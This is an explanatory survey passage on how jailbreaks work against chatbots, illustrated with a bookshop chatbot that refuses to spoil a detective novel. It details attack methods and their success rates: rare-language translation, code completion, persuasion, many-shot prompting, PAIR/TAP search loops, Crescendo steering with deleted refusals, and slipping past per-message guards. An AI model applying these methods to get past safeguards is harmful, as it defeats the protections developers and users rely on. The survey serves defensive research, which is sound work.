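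Translating a request into a less common language exploits an imbalance in the training data. If almost all the examples of refusals are in English, the chatbot may refuse to name the murderer in English but reveal the name in Javanese. Xu and colleagues used requests translated by hand into nine languages. These succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 17% or less on three of the newer models in the table. The nine languages include Italian, which models know well, so the rates for rare languages alone could be higher. They could also be lower if the judge was too generous, as one was in the rare-language test by Nguyen and colleagues.

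A user can also ask for the information in the form of a document. Encyclopedia articles about novels usually give away the ending, so the customer could ask for the plot section of an article about the detective story. The chatbot's pre-training data included thousands of such sections, and its refusal training perhaps none. Asking for a Wikipedia article succeeded on 38% of requests with GPT-4, and on 50% when the prompt also supplied the article's title. It failed every time on Claude v1.3 and had little success in Franco's tests three years later.

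Attacks that ask the model to complete code have remained more effective. The customer might paste an unfinished program that stores facts about the novel, with a blank where the murderer's name should go, and ask the chatbot to finish it. Xu and colleagues explain that such attacks give the model an apparently harmless programming task whose result contains the forbidden content. The method still succeeded 28% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most resistant of the five models in the table, and 80% of the time on Qwen3-235B. On Llama-3-8B it used about 900 tokens per request on average, fewer than any of the other 12 methods that Xu and colleagues tested.

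Stories and poems are harder to assign to one cause. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the success of requests in verse mainly to mismatched generalisation, because pre-training includes a lot of poetry and safety training includes very little. It attributes the success of requests inside stories mainly to competing objectives, because the model has a legitimate-looking literary task to finish. But it adds that both causes probably operate at once. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) similarly argues that asking for structured analysis can shift a model from refusing towards completing the task. For example, a customer might ask for a table of the novel's characters, with a column for each one's part in the crime.

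Unfinished text shows the same overlap. The customer could write most of a review and break off at "in the last chapter we learn that the murderer is". *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to refuse abruptly after three kinds of unfinished text. The model became more vulnerable to most of the kinds left out of training. The paper suggests that the model had learned surface patterns, an example of mismatched generalisation. It also suggests that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's tendency to write coherent text, an example of competing objectives.

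### Persuasion and invented dialogues

The customer who says they read the book years ago and only want to check their memory is using persuasion. Giarrusso and colleagues cite a catalogue of 40 persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority, emotion and urgency. They argue that language models pick up patterns of social influence from the human conversations in their training data. Researchers at the Wharton business school reached a similar view, according to Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (July 2026).

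Persuasion doesn't fit mismatched generalisation well, because the message is in the kind of ordinary English that safety training covers. It fits competing objectives a little better, since a good reason makes helping seem more appropriate. But a good reason can also change what the chatbot ought to do. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaks as failures of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same but the new wording changes the model's response. This describes an encoded question well, but it is less helpful for a customer who claims to have read the book. If the claim is true, naming the murderer spoils nothing, and the chatbot can't check whether it is true.

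Xu and colleagues measured a 62.5% success rate for persuasive rewording on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% on Qwen3-235B. Success rates have been lower on newer models, but they haven't fallen with every release. In Franco's tests, one persuasive message per request succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, the most recent of the three.

Franco used a newer model to write the attack messages for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase from Fable 5. Fable 5 also returned more empty replies, but the gap remained when Franco counted only the attempts that got some text in reply (0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1). A better attacker model should also have widened the gap on other attacks, but the gap was much smaller under one of them, a search with many messages per request. Franco is therefore more confident that resistance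 to persuasion fell than about how much it fell.

Some attacks succeeded even though the answer began with a refusal. Franco read a sample of the successful persuasion attempts on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the answers opened by declining, objecting or offering a lesson, then gave the harmful content anyway. In the bookshop, the chatbot would say that it never reveals endings, then list the clues that prove the gardener did it.

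*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) also found that current defences are strongest against literal changes to the input and weaker against attempts to disguise the user's intent. This fits the contrast between persuasion and Base64 in Franco's results. A developer can add encoded requests to the safety training and expect a refusal every time. With persuasion, the developer has to decide which reasons should count, because a model that learns to ignore all reasons will fail customers who have good ones.

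Many-shot prompting also doesn't clearly belong under one cause. Giarrusso and colleagues describe it as putting many demonstrations of unsafe behaviour into a single prompt. The customer might paste in a hundred invented exchanges in which a bookseller reveals the endings of other novels, then add their own question. The chatbot receives this as one message, although it looks like a long conversation.

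Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. Businesses rely on this when they show a model a few sample answers and ask for more in the same format. Many-shot prompting uses the same ability to teach the model, for the length of one conversation, to answer harmful questions. The prompt acts as a small training set that works against the developer's. One could call this competing objectives, because the examples make a refusal an unlikely continuation, or mismatched generalisation, if safety training contained few prompts that long, but neither label captures the prompt's role as training data.

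The closest measurements are for versions with only a few examples. A prompt of this kind with answers in JSON succeeded on 53% of requests with GPT-4 in 2023 and on none with Claude v1.3. Franco's six fixed forms, which together had almost no success, also included a few example exchanges. The attack relies on adding more examples, so these results don't show how the same models would respond to hundreds of them.

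### Attacker models that search for a message

Finding a good message by hand takes patience, and an attacker model can do much of the work. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It needs only black-box access to the target, and it works in a loop:

1. The attacker model proposes a message.
2. The target model answers it.
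3. A judge scores the answer.
4. If the attack failed, the attacker model receives the message, the answer and the score, and writes a new message.

Suppose the attacker model first writes as a forgetful reader, and the bookshop chatbot offers a summary without spoilers. The judge scores this as a failure. The attacker model might then write as a librarian who needs to catalogue the novel by how the crime is solved. The chatbot receives the librarian's message in a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier exchange.

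With A for the attacker model and jₜ for the judge's score, and the other symbols as before, the loop is

pₜ₊₁ = A(q, p₁, a₁, j₁, …, pₜ, aₜ, jₜ), where each aₜ is a random draw from M(s, pₜ)

PAIR produces a single-turn jailbreak because the target's answer depends only on the latest message, even though the attacker model may learn from a long series of failures.

*Tree of Attacks* (2023) extended this to a search along several lines at once. In its method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker model writes several new versions of each promising message. Before the target receives them, an evaluator discards any that have drifted from the original request. For example, the bookshop chatbot would probably answer a question about whether reviewers liked the ending, but TAP would discard that question because the answer wouldn't name the murderer. TAP tests the remaining versions,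 keeps the highest-scoring ones and branches again from those.

Franco set TAP to write three versions of each message, keep the best four and stop after three rounds. A search could therefore test up to 24 messages: 3 in the first round, 9 in the second and 12 in the third. PAIR could send up to 96, because it ran eight separate loops of 12 steps each. Both stopped early if they succeeded.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, PAIR succeeded 67.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 80% on Qwen3-235B. It used about 74,000 tokens per request on Llama-3-8B, more than 80 times as many as the code-completion attack. When Xu and colleagues tried PAIR's messages on other models, the messages were on average more successful than on the models they were written for. Xu and colleagues suggest that messages developed against a well-defended model can easily get past a weaker one.

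Franco measured these success rates for each search on newer Claude models. The PAIR tests covered only some of the requests, so they are less comparable than the TAP tests.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5's lower rate under TAP comes mostly from its empty replies. Among attempts that got a non-empty reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. These rates may be too low, because the panel of five judges checked only the answers that a first judge had marked as successes. Nobody has checked the panel's decisions by hand on a large scale.

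Franco concludes that attacks that adapt to the target's answers work far better than fixed ones. Part of the difference comes from counting each fixed message separately but each adaptive search only once, however many messages it sends. But the 80 fixed messages that succeeded on Opus 4.8 covered at most about 1% of the 7,826 requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP.

Adaptation may explain less of this than Franco suggests. About half of TAP's successes on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round, before the attacker model had seen any answers. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message did almost as well as a full search. Much of the advantage on these models therefore seems to come from writing a new message for each request. Franco's fixed forms included role-play, which Wei and colleagues attribute to competing objectives, and Base64, which they attribute to mismatched generalisation.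 Both now mostly fail on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, perhaps because a developer can train a model to recognise any fixed wording.

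## How does gradual steering over many messages work?

PAIR and TAP send every message in a new conversation, so the chatbot's input never includes its own earlier replies. A customer who stays in one conversation can use those replies. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, Crescendo.

An attacker using Crescendo starts with a harmless question on a subject close to the forbidden one. In each later message, the attacker refers to something in the chatbot's last reply and asks for a little more. If the chatbot refuses, the attacker deletes that message and tries another. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

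Suppose the bookshop customer begins by asking how detective novels of the 1930s usually hid the murderer from the reader. The chatbot lists four devices, and the customer asks which of them this novel uses. The chatbot answers that the author buries the motive in a minor character's story. The customer asks for more detail, and the chatbot explains that a quarrel over a will in the third chapter matters more than it seems. The customer then asks who gained from the will, and the chatbot declines because the answer would give away the ending. The customer deletes that question and asks how an attentive reader could have spotted the clues, and the chatbot describes them. Finally, the customer asks it to turn those notes into a page for a reading group that has finished the book, and the chatbot names the gardener as the murderer.

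The user never asks who the murderer is in any of the messages that remain in the conversation. In the last one, the user doesn't name the novel or mention the crime, because the chatbot's earlier replies contain both.

Deleting the refused question also removes the refusal from the model's input. If the refusal stayed, the model would be continuing a conversation in which it had just declined to reveal the ending, and would probably decline again. Some chat services let users edit an earlier message, which has the same effect. Russinovich and colleagues started a new conversation when the service didn't allow this.

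### The automated version

Russinovich and colleagues also built a program, Crescendomation, that carries out the attack without a person. It has four parts:

- The attacker model writes each message. It works from a description of Crescendo, examples of successful attacks, its own earlier questions and summaries of the replies.
- The target model answers, with the conversation so far as its input.
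- A judge decides whether the answer completes the forbidden task and estimates how much of the task is done. Another judge checks this reasoning, because the first sometimes recognised that an answer completed the task but wouldn't call it a success, on the grounds that the content broke safety rules.
- A refusal judge checks whether the target declined or a filter blocked the exchange. If so, the program backtracks by deleting the message from the target's conversation.

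The program therefore keeps two records. Let H be the conversation as the target receives it and K the attacker model's own notes. With A for the attacker model and the other symbols as before, each round is

mₜ = A(q, K), and aₜ is a random draw from M(s, H, mₜ)

If the target answers, the program adds mₜ and aₜ to H. If the target refuses, H doesn't change, but K still records that the message failed. The attacker model can therefore learn from every refusal, while the target's input contains only the exchanges in which it answered.

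GPT-4 served as both attacker model and judge, and its own safety training sometimes made it resist writing the attacks. Each run allowed up to ten rounds and ten backtracks. When Russinovich and colleagues varied the number of backtracks on 15 tasks, some tasks succeeded every time without any, while others were hard to complete. Doubling the rounds to 20 made up for only part of the difference.

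### How well Crescendo worked

Russinovich and colleagues tried ten tasks by hand on seven models, with at most four attempts per task, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. On two tasks, a filter in Google's chat service blocked Gemini Pro's answer. They counted both as successes after getting the answers from the same model without the filter.

They then ran the automated version on 50 harmful requests, ten times each, against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They compared it with PAIR, many-shot prompting and two other attacks that use several messages. The first of these two, the Contextual Interaction Attack, prepares its questions in advance, and the second, Chain of Attack, adjusts its messages as the conversation goes on. The table gives the average share of runs that succeeded and the share of requests that succeeded in at least one run.

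| Attack | GPT-4, runs | GPT-4, requests | Gemini Pro, runs | Gemini Pro, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot prompting | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

According to the paper's summary, Crescendo's lead over other attacks was 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. Each figure is the gap between Crescendo's success rate and another attack's, divided by Crescendo's rate. On GPT-4, for example, Crescendo succeeded 56.2% of the time and beat PAIR by 16.2 percentage points, which is 29% of 56.2. In percentage points, the lead was 16.2 to 34.2 on GPT-4 and 40.2 to 58.6 on Gemini Pro.

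Crescendo's lead over most of the other attacks shrinks when we count the requests that were answered at least once in ten runs. On GPT-4, that was 98% of requests with Crescendo and 86% with many-shot prompting. The many-shot figures may also be too low. Russinovich and colleagues had to take their examples from a public dataset because the original attack's examples came from a private model, and they used 100 examples instead of the recommended 128.

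When Russinovich and colleagues took messages that had worked on one model and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, most tasks still succeeded, but less often than with messages written for the target model. Two difficult tasks almost never succeeded. A message like "tell me more about the second one" may not work if the new model has listed different things. This makes it harder to build a fixed set of test conversations, so the researchers recommend generating new ones for each model.

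### Why the earlier conversation matters

Russinovich and colleagues looked for the cause by studying Llama-2 70B, whose output probabilities they could read. They chose a mild task, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. Message A asked about the history of swearing, message B asked about the word itself, and message C asked for a paragraph using "it". The model usually began a refusal with "I" and an agreement with "Sure", so they used the probabilities of these two tokens to measure how likely it was to refuse or agree.

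| Messages sent | Chance of agreeing to the last one |
|---|---|
| B | 36.2% |
| A, B | 99.99% |
| B, C | 17.3% |
| A, B, C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C with the word named | Under 1% |

Message B was identical in the top two rows, but the model became almost certain to agree once it had answered A. In the last two rows, the model's earlier replies were present both times, and only the user's wording changed. The model went back to refusing when the user named the word, so the earlier replies helped partly by letting the user avoid naming it.

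Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of the model's own replies by cutting its answer to B down to the first sentence and then restoring it one sentence at a time. The model generally became more likely to agree to C as the answer grew, but less likely when a restored sentence pointed out that the word was controversial. The chance of agreeing still reached 100% when the most influential sentence was left out, which suggests that the attack relies on the accumulated text more than on any one sentence. All of these results come from a single conversation with one model.

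*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a later Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), examined what happens inside a model during such a conversation. It used Llama-3-8B and a version with circuit breakers, a form of extra training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated Crescendo still succeeded 54.2% of the time on the version with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% on the ordinary version.

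Bullwinkel and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell from this internal activity whether an answer was harmful. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final answer fixed and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received. The classifiers tended to label fewer words of the answer harmful as the model received more of the conversation. Adding just one earlier exchange usually produced the largest drop. When a direct request replaced the conversation, the classifiers labelled much more of the same answer harmful.

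In the bookshop, the page naming the gardener would then look like a spoiler after "who is the murderer?" but like ordinary literary discussion after four questions about clues. Safety training that relies on the page looking like a spoiler would miss it in the second case.

Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message, and the classifiers gave nearly identical results. This counts against a literal foot-in-the-door explanation, in which the model sticks to what it has already agreed to do. The effect comes from the text in the input, whoever wrote it. In practice, an attacker still needs the model to write the replies, because they contain information the attacker doesn't have.

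The model's earlier replies also mattered more in some conversations than in others. When the researchers hid these replies from the model as it processed the final answer, the classifiers labelled more of the answer harmful in some conversations, but their labels changed little in others. Where the labels changed little, the user's own harmless-looking messages probably did most of the steering. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the classifiers may be detecting some other difference between long conversations and the single exchanges used to train them.

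Ha, Kim and colleagues found further evidence in *M2S* that the content can matter more than the back-and-forth. They rewrote human testers' multi-turn jailbreaks as single structured messages, such as numbered lists, and these remained effective, although writing them depended on conversations the testers had already held.

### Messages that pass one at a time

A Crescendo attack, like the questions that ruled out five suspects in turn, can get past a guard classifier that scores each message separately. Suppose the bookshop's guard blocks any message that scores above 0.5. The table gives invented scores for each of the five remaining messages in the customer's conversation, alone and together with everything before it.

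| Subject of the message | Message alone | Conversation so far |
|---|---|---|
| How 1930s novels hid the murderer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Which devices this novel uses | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| More about one device | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| How a reader could spot the clues | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| A reading-group page from those notes | 0.10 | 0.85 |

No single message scores close to the threshold. The message that finally gets the murderer's name has one of the lowest scores, because a request to turn notes into a page is harmless in most conversations. A guard that reads the whole conversation also reads the notes, and it blocks the request.

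Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the question about clues, but it would also block readers who have finished the book and ask only that question. Adding up the scores doesn't help either, because the customer's five messages total 0.80, while 20 innocent questions at 0.05 each would total 1.00. The guard has to judge the messages in relation to one another, which is what conversation-level monitoring does.

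*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) builds a defence on the same observation. The defence treats the middle messages of a multi-turn jailbreak as harmless and trains the model to refuse only at the end, with the whole conversation as input. On OLMoE, a small open model, this raised the harmlessness score under a strong multi-turn attack to between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 0.20 for a version that treated each message separately.

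Screening the chatbot's answers can also help, as when the Gemini filter blocked two of the ten tasks. An attacker can make screening harder by spreading the information over several answers. Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) found in *Speak Easy* that ordinary questions asked over several steps and in several languages readily draw out harmful answers that are informative and actionable, the two qualities that make such answers useful.

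### Cisco's test of 15 models

The security vendor Cisco published a much larger comparison in May 2026. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for the single-turn prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for the multi-turn attacks. The table shows nine of the models.

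| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
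| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Single-turn results alone can mislead a buyer. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite against single-turn attacks but worse against multi-turn attacks, where Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of all 15 models.

All three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones, even though allowing more messages can't weaken the best possible attack. *SEMA*, which presents a method for training attacker models, describes single-turn attacks as a special case of multi-turn ones, because an attacker who may send several messages can always send the best single message and stop. The Nova results must therefore depend on the particular attacks Cisco used, and its single prompts evidently worked better on these models than its conversations did. Conley and Chang selected the prompts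 partly for their high success rates and describe their analysis as comparative, not causal. The differences in the table are therefore poor estimates of the effect of extra messages alone.

The multi-turn rates in the table are per attack, and the 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 4.8 each. The share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded could be considerably higher, so the table's rates aren't directly comparable with rates that count whole conversations, such as those for Crescendo.

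Crescendo was the least successful of the five multi-turn strategies in the test, with a success rate of 20.04% across all the models. Role-play was the most successful, at 29.89%. The model mattered far more than the strategy, since the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 points apart within each strategy. Turning on reasoning, a setting that has the model work through a problem before answering, roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast.

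Cisco sells products for protecting AI systems, so it benefits if buyers conclude that models alone are unsafe. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a company might add to a deployed product. A bookshop using Gemini 3 Pro with a good guard might have seen a much lower rate than 73.35%, but the test can't show how much lower.

### How much comes from extra tries?

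Multi-turn attacks may work mostly because sending several messages gives an attacker more chances to succeed, with gradual steering adding little. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with a single message, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and learning from the replies. But if every request were equally hard, five separate messages with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The real figure for separate messages would probably be lower because some requests are harder than others. Even so, the comparison can't distinguish the effect of steering from that of repetition.

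In the swear-word experiment, the model agreed to message B 36.2% of the time when B was sent alone and 99.99% of the time when it followed message A. Both figures are for a single try at the same message, so extra tries can't explain the difference. The experiment covers only one conversation, and it's still unclear how much of the high success rates for complete attacks comes from steering like this.

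Newer multi-turn agents succeed much more often when given extra tries. In *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plans many different conversations for each request, each with its own persona, setting and route to the goal. A second model carries out the plans, a judge scores every answer from 1 to 5, and a separate component rewrites a message when the score falls. X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of requests against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3. Against a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist multi-turn attacks, its success rate rose from 70.7% with 10 plans per request to 97.6% with 40.

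*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such budgets on five multi-turn attacks. Foot-In-The-Door, like Crescendo, asks for a little more each time, and ActorBreaker approaches the subject through people or things connected with it. With the large budget, each of the five attacks ran as originally designed, sending up to 50 messages to the target. With the small budget, an attack could send at most 10 messages, retry each step up to three times and never start over. The attacks' inventors had also used different judges, so Zhang and colleagues rescored the small-budget results and counted only successes that three judges agreed on.

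| Attack | GPT-4o, large budget | GPT-4o, small budget | GPT-4o, small budget, three judges | GPT-5, large budget | GPT-5, small budget | GPT-5, small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
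| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |

Across the four models tested, the smaller budget lowered the success rates of X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker by between 12 and 36 points but barely changed Crescendo's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to the design of those three attacks, which can start over, backtrack repeatedly or switch to a new approach when they have messages to spare. The choice of judge affected Foot-In-The-Door's rate much more than the budget did. Once every attack had the same budget and judges, Chain of Attack's rate on GPT-4o fell from the highest to well below Crescendo's.

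These results support the objection for some attacks and partly weaken it for Crescendo. Repeating a whole Crescendo conversation still helps. In the original tests on GPT-4, a single run succeeded 56.2% of the time, while at least one of ten runs succeeded for 98% of the requests. Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with one another, so their experiment doesn't show how well ten separate single-turn messages would have worked.

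*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with single messages, allowing one try at each. Each conversation followed a fixed script of two to six messages, so the attacker couldn't adapt or retry after a refusal. For the same harmful requests, the conversations succeeded more often than single messages from another attack generator, and the gap grew as the conversations got longer.

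This is better evidence for an effect of conversation itself, but the comparison is biased towards the conversations. Song and colleagues kept only scripts that had already succeeded against several open models, while the single messages were not filtered this way. Extra tries also raised the scripts' success rate on GPT-4.1-mini, from 74.8% with one try to 88.4% with ten, as scored by one of the judges. The attacker sent the same messages each time, so the added successes come from random variation in the model's answers.

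In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B over several messages in an ordinary chat window. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 requests, for at most 30 minutes each. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined. On the fourth, the testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a success rate of zero for automated attacks.

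Of the successful attacks, 91.62% took more than one message. This doesn't show that all of them used steering, because a tester whose first message fails will naturally send another. A conversation of six messages might contain gradual steps towards the goal, or five failed attempts followed by one that worked. The testers reported using a tactic much like Crescendo, a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request. But they also used tactics that can work in a single message, such as disguising the text.

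The testers also had other advantages. They could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit and choose among three temperature settings, while the automated attacks stopped after a set number of steps. Li and colleagues therefore caution against comparing the results one-to-one, and suggest restricting human testers to a single turn in future work. If those testers had the same 30 minutes and started a new conversation for every message, the effect of the conversation could be separated from the effects of human skill and extra tries.

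Part of the advantage may come from reading each reply before writing the next message. When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between attacks, how an attack wrote its messages affected success more than its rules for retrying. The two best ways of writing messages, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, both base each message on the conversation so far. Combining Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying produced an attack that beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* found that its defence worked better against recorded human conversations than against X-Teaming, and concluded that the main remaining difficulty was the attacker's ability to adapt, not the number of turns.

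Limiting the number of messages would therefore hinder some attacks much more than others. X-Teaming is much less effective when it can't start over, but Crescendo needs few messages when it works. In its original tests, the quickest success on most tasks took fewer than five turns, about as many as a customer might need to get help choosing a novel.

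## Are jailbreaks one technique or many?

The bookshop customer can now get the murderer's name with a suffix of odd symbols, a question in Base64, a story about having read the book years ago, or a conversation about clues. These may be versions of one technique, or they may have little in common except the result. The shop's developer needs to know which, because that determines how much work remains after blocking one of them.

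If jailbreaks were one technique, a defence that stopped one kind would stop the others. A model that resisted one kind better than other models would also resist the other kinds better. Successful jailbreaks of every kind would produce the same pattern in a model's internal activity. Recent studies offer evidence on all three predictions, though few were designed to test them.

### Does one defence stop them all?

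Past defences have usually stopped some jailbreaks and missed others. Claude v1.3 refused role-play prompts but answered the same requests in other forms. Circuit breakers stopped most single-turn attacks but not Crescendo, a multi-turn attack.

Xu and colleagues made a broader comparison, running 13 attacks on two small models with and without each of five defences. The table shows how much three of the defences reduced each attack's success rate on Mistral-7B, a model from 2023. A figure of 100% means the attack stopped working, and 50% means it worked half as often. Llama Guard reads text, whereas Hidden State Guard reads the model's internal activity before the model starts to answer.

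| Attack | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 24.5% | 96.2% | 46.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 33.4% | 100% | 67.6% |
| ActorBreaker (multi-turn) | 21.2% | 31.8% | 62.9% |
| Other languages | 87.4% | 20.3% | 86.3% |
| Code to complete | 95.8% | 100% | 80.1% |

The numbers within each column vary too much for these attacks to be one technique. Hidden State Guard stopped every persuasive message but missed most of the translated requests, and Llama Guard did nearly the reverse. Still, Hidden State Guard cut the success rate of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models. Attacks that look very different to a reader can evidently have enough in common inside the model for one detector to catch them.

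A model may also learn to refuse the form of a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable parameters, first in plain form and then rewritten with eleven single-turn attacks. Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the attacks, although the models may also have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to understand the answers.

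Yet FAR.AI found that even attackers with little skill could jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time. The two tests used different requests and judges, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But a buyer who saw only the MLCommons result could have concluded that jailbreaks didn't make this model less safe.

### Do models rank alike under every method?

Xu and colleagues also compared ten undefended models under all 13 attacks. The table shows success rates for four of the attacks on four of the models. ReNeLLM hides a request inside a harmless-looking task, GPTFuzzer produces many variations on complete jailbreak prompts, and Flip reorders the text of the request.

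| Attack | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o1-mini | Qwen2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 79.5% | 27.0% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 1.0% | 64.0% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.5% | 25.0% | 53.0% | 73.0% |
| Flip | 26.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 51.0% |

Each of these four models was the most resistant of all ten to one of the attacks. A developer choosing the more resistant of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have picked a different model depending on whether they tested with ReNeLLM or GPTFuzzer. In Cisco's later test, the order of Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite similarly reversed between single messages and conversations.

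The rankings are still related, however. Averaged over the 13 attacks, success rates ranged from 16.8% on o1-mini to 61.9% on Mistral-7B, and o1-mini was among the three most resistant models for 12 of the 13. Some models are better defended in general, so results for one attack help predict results for another, though the prediction can be badly wrong for a particular pair of models.

### Why the classifications disagree

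Counting jailbreak techniques requires a way to decide when two attacks use the same one. Researchers published several classifications in 2025 and 2026, and these differ even in how many groups they contain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's technical report on its July 2026 tests, contains one of the newest.

The table shows how five classifications would handle the message that PAIR's attacker model wrote to the bookshop chatbot as a librarian.

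| Classification | What it sorts | Groups | The librarian message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues | How a prompt influences the model | 7 families | Impersonation, persuasion or both |
| Xu and colleagues | The main mechanism, which may be a search method | 7 types | Attacks that use a language model |
| Iyer and colleagues | Attacks, with search methods listed separately | 430 attack types and 77 search methods | PAIR in one list, the message in the other |
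| Timm and colleagues | The pieces that make up a prompt | 67 building blocks | Left out, because PAIR adapts to the target |
| Maple and colleagues | The main way a prompt gets past safety controls | 17 mechanisms in 8 categories | Exactly one of the 17 |

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing what a prompt does with how someone found it. Xu and colleagues have one type for attacks written by language models and another for human strategies such as persuasion. But PAIR's attacker model can write a persuasive message that a person could also write by hand. The classification would put these two attacks in different groups even though the chatbot would receive identical text.

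One search method can also produce several kinds of attack. PAIR might produce a prompt written in a librarian's voice in one attempt and a prompt asking for unfinished code to be completed in the next. Iyer and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying search methods separately from the attacks they produce. They class GCG's suffixes as a way to obscure a request from input filters.

To estimate what an attack costs, a developer needs to know how attackers find it, since a search that takes thousands of queries is expensive and easy to notice. The developer also needs to know what the prompt does in order to write examples for safety training.

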